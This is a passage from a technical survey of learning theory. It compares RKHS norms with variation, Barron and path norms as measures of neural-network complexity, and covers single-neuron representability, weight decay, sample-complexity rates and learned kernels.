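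Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between whether a norm is useful as a penalty and whether it explains generalisation. Weight decay, for example, often improves test performance although the weight norm is an unreliable measure of complexity. Similarly, the accuracy gains from the penalties of Bietti and colleagues do not by themselves show that the RKHS norm explains generalisation.

### The missing test on trained deep networks

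No study appears to have estimated an RKHS norm for a large set of trained deep networks and compared it with their test errors. The main norm comparisons by Jiang and colleagues do not include an RKHS norm. Estimating the norm is impractical for the layered convolutional kernel, because even evaluating the kernel is intractable. Bietti and Mairal also caution that training may not control the norm well.

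The closest evidence comes from special cases. The measure yᵀH⁻¹y followed the test error of very wide two-layer networks as label noise increased, but it is computed from the data rather than the trained network. Bietti and colleagues tracked a lower bound on the norm of VGG-11 networks, mainly to study robustness.

A simpler kernel would allow a direct test. One could record each network's outputs at a fixed set of inputs and compute the lower bound on the squared norm that Cinquin and colleagues use as a penalty. Dividing this bound by the squared margin would remove the effect of scaling the outputs. Comparing networks trained on the same data would test whether those with smaller norms generalise better, and varying the amount of data or label noise would test whether the norm's size predicts the error. The results could differ between kernels, so a failure with one kernel would not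 rule out the others.

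## Functions that networks represent cheaply but RKHS norms do not

A single neuron can compute some functions whose RKHS norm is infinite, even when the kernel is derived from a neural network. Several researchers have therefore studied other norms that are small for functions that need only a few neurons.

### One neuron with an infinite norm

Take a two-layer ReLU network with a random, fixed first layer, and let its width go to infinity. Write φᵥ(x) = relu(w·x + b) for the neuron with weights and bias v = (w, b), and let τ be the distribution of v. Training changes only the output weights, so the network computes

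f(x) = ∫ p(v) φᵥ(x) dτ(v),

where p(v) is the output weight on neuron v. The matching kernel is the average of φᵥ(x)φᵥ(x′) over τ. The squared RKHS norm of f is the smallest average of p(v)² among all the choices of p that produce f.

Suppose there are only m possible neurons, all equally likely, and none is a combination of the others. A function equal to one of these neurons requires p to be m at that neuron and 0 elsewhere. The average of p² is then m²/m = m, so the neuron's RKHS norm is √m, which grows without limit as m increases. With a million possible neurons, the norm is 1,000.

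With a continuous range of neurons, one could approximate the target neuron by spreading the weight evenly over neurons that point in similar directions. If those directions have total probability q, the resulting function has an RKHS norm of 1/√q. In 100 dimensions, directions within 30 degrees of a given one have total probability below 10⁻³¹, so even this approximation has a norm above 10¹⁵. Training the first layer avoids the need for such a large norm by turning one neuron to the right direction.

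Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, points out that a single neuron generally lies outside this RKHS. For inputs and weights on a sphere, this follows from the formula for the squared norm, Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ. The kernel is an average over neurons, so a neuron's squared component cᵢ², averaged over all directions of the neuron, equals the eigenvalue λᵢ. Each eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore adds 1 to the squared norm on average. There are infinitely many such eigenfunctions, and by symmetry the norm is the same for every direction, so every neuron has infinite norm.

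Training both layers in the kernel regime helps only a little. The NTK gives rough functions smaller norms, but the decay rates in the section on gradient descent imply that a ReLU neuron still has infinite norm when the inputs have three or more dimensions.

### Approximating a neuron with fixed features

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that functions of moderate norm sometimes cannot approximate the neuron well. Its infinite norm would matter less if they always could.

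For example, suppose the target is w·x, where w is a unit vector in d dimensions. A network that can choose its direction needs only one linear neuron to represent this function. Now suppose the learner can only combine r linear functions with random directions. These directions span a random r-dimensional subspace, and the projection of w onto it has an average squared length of r/d. If r is at most d/2, the mean squared error on standard normal inputs is almost certain to be at least 1/4.

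For ReLU neurons, the cost can be exponential. The features may be any functions drawn from a distribution fixed in advance, as long as they are not exponentially large. They could be neurons of an untrained deep network, or kernel functions centred on training inputs. Yehudai and Shamir show that for standard normal inputs in d dimensions, there is a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of at most 6d⁴ + 1 that is very expensive to approximate. With high probability, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

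(number of features) × (largest coefficient) ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. The proof has four steps.

1. Add about 6d² ReLU functions of one variable, with alternating signs, to make a zigzag wave ψ.
2. Apply the wave to w·x, where w has length d and a random direction. The result oscillates so fast that it is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function. The average squared correlation shrinks exponentially with d.
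3. A combination of features therefore has almost no correlation with a typical wave, and cannot approximate it, unless the number of features or their coefficients are exponentially large.
4. The wave is a sum of ReLU neurons that share one direction. If the features could approximate all those neurons cheaply, they could also approximate the wave, so at least one of the neurons must be expensive.

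The required accuracy is very high for such a large neuron. If the weight vector is rescaled to length 1, the permitted root mean square error is 0.14/d³, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for d = 100. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient but rough approximation. Still, gradient methods can learn a single ReLU neuron efficiently, at least in the usual analyses without a bias, so a theory based on fixed features does not capture something that training can do.

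### The variation norm

The variation norm replaces the average of p² with the average of |p|, and also allows all the weight to sit on a single neuron. For networks of finite width, it is the smallest value of

|a₁| + … + |aₘ|

among all the ways of writing f as a sum of terms aⱼφⱼ, where each φⱼ is a neuron with a weight vector of length 1. (Infinite networks may come closer to the minimum, so the exact definition uses integrals.) A single normalised neuron has variation norm at most 1, however many other neurons are available.

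In *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, Li, Liu and Shi (2026) study a family of norms between the two, based on the average of |p| raised to a power between 1 and 2. In the example with m equally likely neurons, a single neuron has the following norms.

| Possible neurons | Power 2 (RKHS norm) | Power 1.5 | Power 1 (variation norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 22 | 1 |
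| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The variation norm is never larger than the RKHS norm, because the average of |p| is at most the square root of the average of p². For a linear function w·x on the sphere, with w of length 1, Bach shows that the RKHS norm grows as √d. The variation norm stays at most 2 for every d, because w·x = relu(w·x) − relu(−w·x).

The literature also uses several closely related quantities, listed here without biases.

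| Name | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Variation norm | Smallest sum of \|aⱼ\| over representations with normalised neurons | The function |
| Barron norm | Smallest average of \|a\|·‖w‖ over distributions of neurons that produce f | The function |
| Path norm | Sum of \|aⱼ\|·‖wⱼ‖ for a particular network | The weights |
| Spectral Barron norm | Integral of ‖ω‖·\|f̂(ω)\| over all frequencies ω | The function |

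For ReLU networks, the variation and Barron norms are equal if both measure the length of w in the same way. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) explains that the path norm is a finite-width version of the Barron norm, but it can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, adding two neurons that cancel each other increases the path norm, although rescaling a neuron leaves it unchanged. The path norm that did fairly well in the large comparisons in the previous section is a different quantity, because it squares the products of weights before adding them.

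These definitions work best for ReLU, whose output doubles when its input doubles. For activations such as tanh, *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) defines a norm that multiplies the absolute output weight by a chosen increasing function of the size of the inner weights and bias. If that function grows fast enough, the norm bounds the derivatives of f up to a chosen order. The user can then require more or less smoothness without changing the activation.

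### Stability and noise under the variation norm

The variation norm also bounds the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 has a slope of at most 1, so a sum of such neurons satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (|a₁| + … + |aₘ|) · ‖x − x′‖.

The representation with the smallest sum gives the tightest bound, which is the variation norm. A classifier with margin 1 and variation norm 20 therefore has a safe radius of at least 0.05. The NTK's RKHS norm gives no such guarantee for ReLU networks.

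A function can have a small Lipschitz constant and a large variation norm. A zigzag with slopes +1 and −1 has Lipschitz constant 1, but each turn adds 2 to its variation norm.

The variation norm also limits how well functions can fit random labels. Among functions of variation norm at most V, the best match to random signs is V times a single neuron or its negative, because a weighted average of neurons cannot match the signs better than its best neuron does. For inputs of length 1 and neurons without biases, the Rademacher complexity is at most 2V/√n. This has the same form as the RKHS bound of λ/√n for K(x, x) = 1, even though the class now contains single neurons.

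Fitting n random signs therefore requires a variation norm of order √n. The sum of bumps from the section on adversarial robustness fits random signs with a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the variation norm also greatly overstates how unstable that function is. Replacing the RKHS norm with the variation norm does not remove the conflict between measuring stability and measuring generalisation with a single number.

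### How weight decay controls a function norm

The first section showed that networks computing the same function can have different sums of squared weights. For two-layer ReLU networks, however, a function's variation norm determines the smallest sum of squared weights needed to compute it.

For one neuron a·relu(w·x), the squares satisfy

(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 ≥ |a|·‖w‖,

with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. Rescaling the neuron changes neither the function nor the right-hand side, so one can balance any neuron in this way. In the first section's example, the balanced version is a = w = 1, where half the sum of squares equals the product |a|·|w|.

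Rescaling each neuron so that its input and output weights have equal norm reduces half the sum of squared weights to the path norm. Minimising the path norm over all networks that represent the function then gives the variation norm. Rosasco's MIT lecture slides, *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, list weight decay, the path norm and the sum of absolute output weights with normalised neurons as equivalent penalties for ReLU networks.

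Gradient descent with weight decay also tends to balance the neurons. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, and with very small steps, the loss gradient changes a² and ‖w‖² by equal amounts, so only weight decay changes their difference, which it shrinks exponentially.

Minimising the training loss plus weight decay is equivalent to minimising the loss plus a function norm, although the weight norm of a network partway through training is still a poor measure of its function. This equivalence depends on training the first layer. In the kernel regime, plain gradient descent finds the correction to the initial function with the smallest NTK norm.

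The equivalence also holds only for networks with two layers of weights. If a signal passes through three weights whose product is c > 0, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 3c^(2/3). Doubling the function doubles c, which multiplies this minimum by only about 1.59, whereas a norm would double.

### Total change of slope

For functions of one variable, the norm that weight decay controls has a simple geometric meaning. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied infinitely wide ReLU networks with a penalty on all weights except the hidden neurons' biases. They proved that the cost of a function depends on

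∫ |f″(x)| dx,

its total change of slope. The function relu(x) changes slope once, from 0 to 1, and costs 1. A tent with slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0 costs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Functions that keep rising or falling at both ends may cost more than the integral. For example, f(x) = x never changes slope, but it takes two neurons and costs 2.

If the neurons are relu(x − b), with biases b spread evenly along a line, representing a function f requires an output weight of f″(b) at each b. The corresponding squared RKHS norm is the integral of |f″|². If f is relu(x) with its corner rounded off over a width h, so that the slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, then f″ = 1/h over that width. The integral of |f″| is therefore 1, and the integral of |f″|² is 1/h. The second integral is 100 for h = 0.01 and infinite for a true corner.

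The variation norm performs poorly when the labels are noisy. In the earlier example, n points are evenly spaced on an interval of length 1, and 10% of the labels are flipped. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives the smallest possible total change of slope. This interpolant crosses zero at the same places as the Laplace interpolant, so it has the same test error of 18%. But its variation norm is about 0.7n², or 700,000 for 1,000 points, compared with 600 for the Laplace norm. A generalisation bound based on the variation norm is therefore even less informative here.

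*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and Srebro, 2019) extends the formula to functions of d variables using the Radon transform, which gives a function's integral over each hyperplane, specified by direction and offset. Roughly, the norm applies the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives) to the power (d + 1)/2, takes the Radon transform and integrates the absolute value of the result. A ReLU neuron is linear except for a crease along one hyperplane, so this transform is a single spike with a finite integral. When d = 1, the formula reduces to the total change of slope.

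Because the power grows with d, many functions of many variables still have large norms. Ongie and colleagues prove that a function has finite norm if its derivatives up to some order above d + 1 are absolutely integrable. They also prove a depth separation: some functions have infinite norm for one hidden layer but finite norm for a deeper network. The variation norm's main advantage is therefore for functions that depend on a few directions, rather than for smooth functions in general.

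### How much data each norm needs

Bach calculated how fast the error bounds fall as the number of examples grows, assuming the learner finds the best function within a norm limit. The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the bound, for ReLU neurons and 20 input dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Target | Variation norm | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 4 | 4 |
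| Sum of a fixed number of ReLU neurons | 4 | 8 million |
| Sum of Lipschitz functions, each of one direction | 16 | 8 million |
| Lipschitz function of three unknown directions | 64 | 8 million |
| Any Lipschitz function | 8 million | 8 million |

If the target depends on x only through w·x, its variation norm depends on that one-dimensional function and not on the input dimension d. The learner can put all its neurons along w without knowing w in advance. The RKHS norm lacks this advantage because concentrating the weight on one direction makes the average of p² infinite. Bach shows that the smoothness a function needs to belong to the RKHS grows as d/2 even for such functions.

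The figures for the RKHS norm come from upper bounds, which do not by themselves prove that kernel methods need so much data. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound that does: for the hardest functions of limited Barron norm, the excess error of any kernel method falls no faster than n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. For networks with a limited path norm, Liu and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−(d + 2)/(2d + 2)), so 3.8 times as much data is enough to halve it. Li and colleagues improve the exponent to −(d + 3)/(2d + 3), which reduces the factor to 3.7, and show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

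These comparisons concern rates, but *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* also reports numerical bounds below 1 for heavily overparameterised shallow networks. Its bound grows only logarithmically with width. Its version of the path norm is based on distance from initialisation and, unlike the ordinary path norm, changes when one rescales a neuron, so it does not depend on the function alone.

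### Banach spaces and learned kernels

The functions with finite variation norm form a reproducing kernel Banach space. A Banach space is a complete normed space that need not have an inner product. "Reproducing" means that |f(x)| is at most a constant times the norm of f, where the constant may depend on x. Rosasco notes that, despite the name, such a space generally has no symmetric, positive definite kernel from which one can calculate solutions.

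Guarantees for reproducing kernel Banach spaces can be weak when each neuron has many parameters. In *Error bounds for learning in reproducing kernel Banach spaces*, Liu (2025) studies infinitely wide networks whose neurons each have k > 2 parameters and proves an error bound that falls as n^(−1/k), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 parameters per neuron, halving the bound takes about 10³⁰ times as much data.

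Another way to describe the variation norm uses RKHSs but lets the kernel vary. Suppose f = a₁φ₁ + … + aₘφₘ, where the neurons have probabilities τ₁, …, τₘ and none is a combination of the others. The squared RKHS norm is

a₁²/τ₁ + … + aₘ²/τₘ.

For output weights of 3 and 1 and equal probabilities, the squared norm is 18 + 2 = 20, so the norm is about 4.5. Probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 reduce the squared norm to 12 + 4 = 16, so the norm is 4, which is also the sum of the absolute output weights. No other probabilities give a smaller norm. The variation norm is thus the smallest RKHS norm that f can have under any distribution of neurons.

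Chen (2023), in *Neural Hilbert Ladders*, extends this idea to deep networks. The ladder starts with the space of linear functions. To build the next space, one chooses a probability distribution over functions h in the current one and defines the kernel

K(x, x′) = average of σ(h(x))σ(h(x′)),

where σ is the activation function. The RKHS of this kernel is the next level, and a network with L layers corresponds to a ladder with L levels.

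Chen measures the complexity of f by multiplying its RKHS norm at the top level by the sizes of the distributions chosen at the lower levels, and minimising this product over all ladders. A single ReLU neuron has low complexity under this measure, because if the distribution puts all its probability on the linear function w·x, the kernel is relu(w·x)relu(w·x′), and the neuron has norm 1 in the kernel's RKHS.

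For two-layer ReLU networks, Chen's measure equals the Barron norm. At any depth, if the activation's output is never larger in magnitude than its input, the measure bounds both the function's largest output and its Lipschitz constant on inputs of length at most 1. Chen also proves generalisation guarantees for functions of limited complexity. With a trained kernel, a function can have a small norm and still generalise poorly. Chen's measure addresses this by including how hard the kernel is to reach as well as the function's norm under it.

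The theory also allows features to change during training, as they do in practical networks. Chen divides each layer's sum by the width m, instead of by √m as in the kernel regime, and shows that training then changes the kernels at each level even at infinite width. For some activations and depths, adding a layer gives a strictly larger space of functions.

Chen's numerical examples use synthetic tasks, and minimising over every ladder would be difficult for a large trained network. For ReLU, the measure is only a quasi-norm, so the complexity of a sum of two functions can exceed the sum of their complexities, though only by a limited factor.

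### The case for RKHS norms

RKHS norms are much easier to work with. The minimum-norm interpolant is unique, has an exact formula and combines n known functions.

Bach shows that a solution with the smallest variation norm also needs at most n neurons, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A standard algorithm adds neurons one at a time, searching at each step for the neuron that best matches the remaining error. If every search succeeded, the training error after t steps would exceed its minimum by an amount at most proportional to 1/t. For ReLU neurons, however, finding the best match is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is efficient only when the input data have low rank. Ordinary training may find good networks anyway, but there is no guarantee that their variation norm is close to the minimum.

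A suitable kernel can also give individual neurons small norms. Under the convolutional kernel of Bietti and Mairal, the bound on a smooth neuron's norm depends on the Euclidean length of its filter but not on the input dimension. For a smoothed ReLU neuron, the bound is moderate at length 1 but enormous at length 2. This is consistent with Yehudai and Shamir's result, where the neuron that is hard to represent has weights of length d³. The objection is therefore most serious for neurons with sharp corners or large weights. Smoothing the ReLU avoids the infinite norm, but it also changes the function.

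Li and colleagues cite another limitation of RKHSs, a theorem that no RKHS on an uncountable compact set contains every continuous function. The space of functions with finite variation norm has the same limitation, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the variation norm. Every function in that space is Lipschitz, and many continuous functions are not.

The advantage of the variation norm also depends on the task. Rosasco notes that shallow networks often do no better than kernel methods in practice, although theory shows they can do better. The theory of these Banach spaces leaves out the layered structure that probably explains much of the success of convolutional networks and transformers. The convolutional kernel's norm includes part of that structure through patches and pooling, while the variation norm of a two-layer network treats an image as an unstructured list of numbers.
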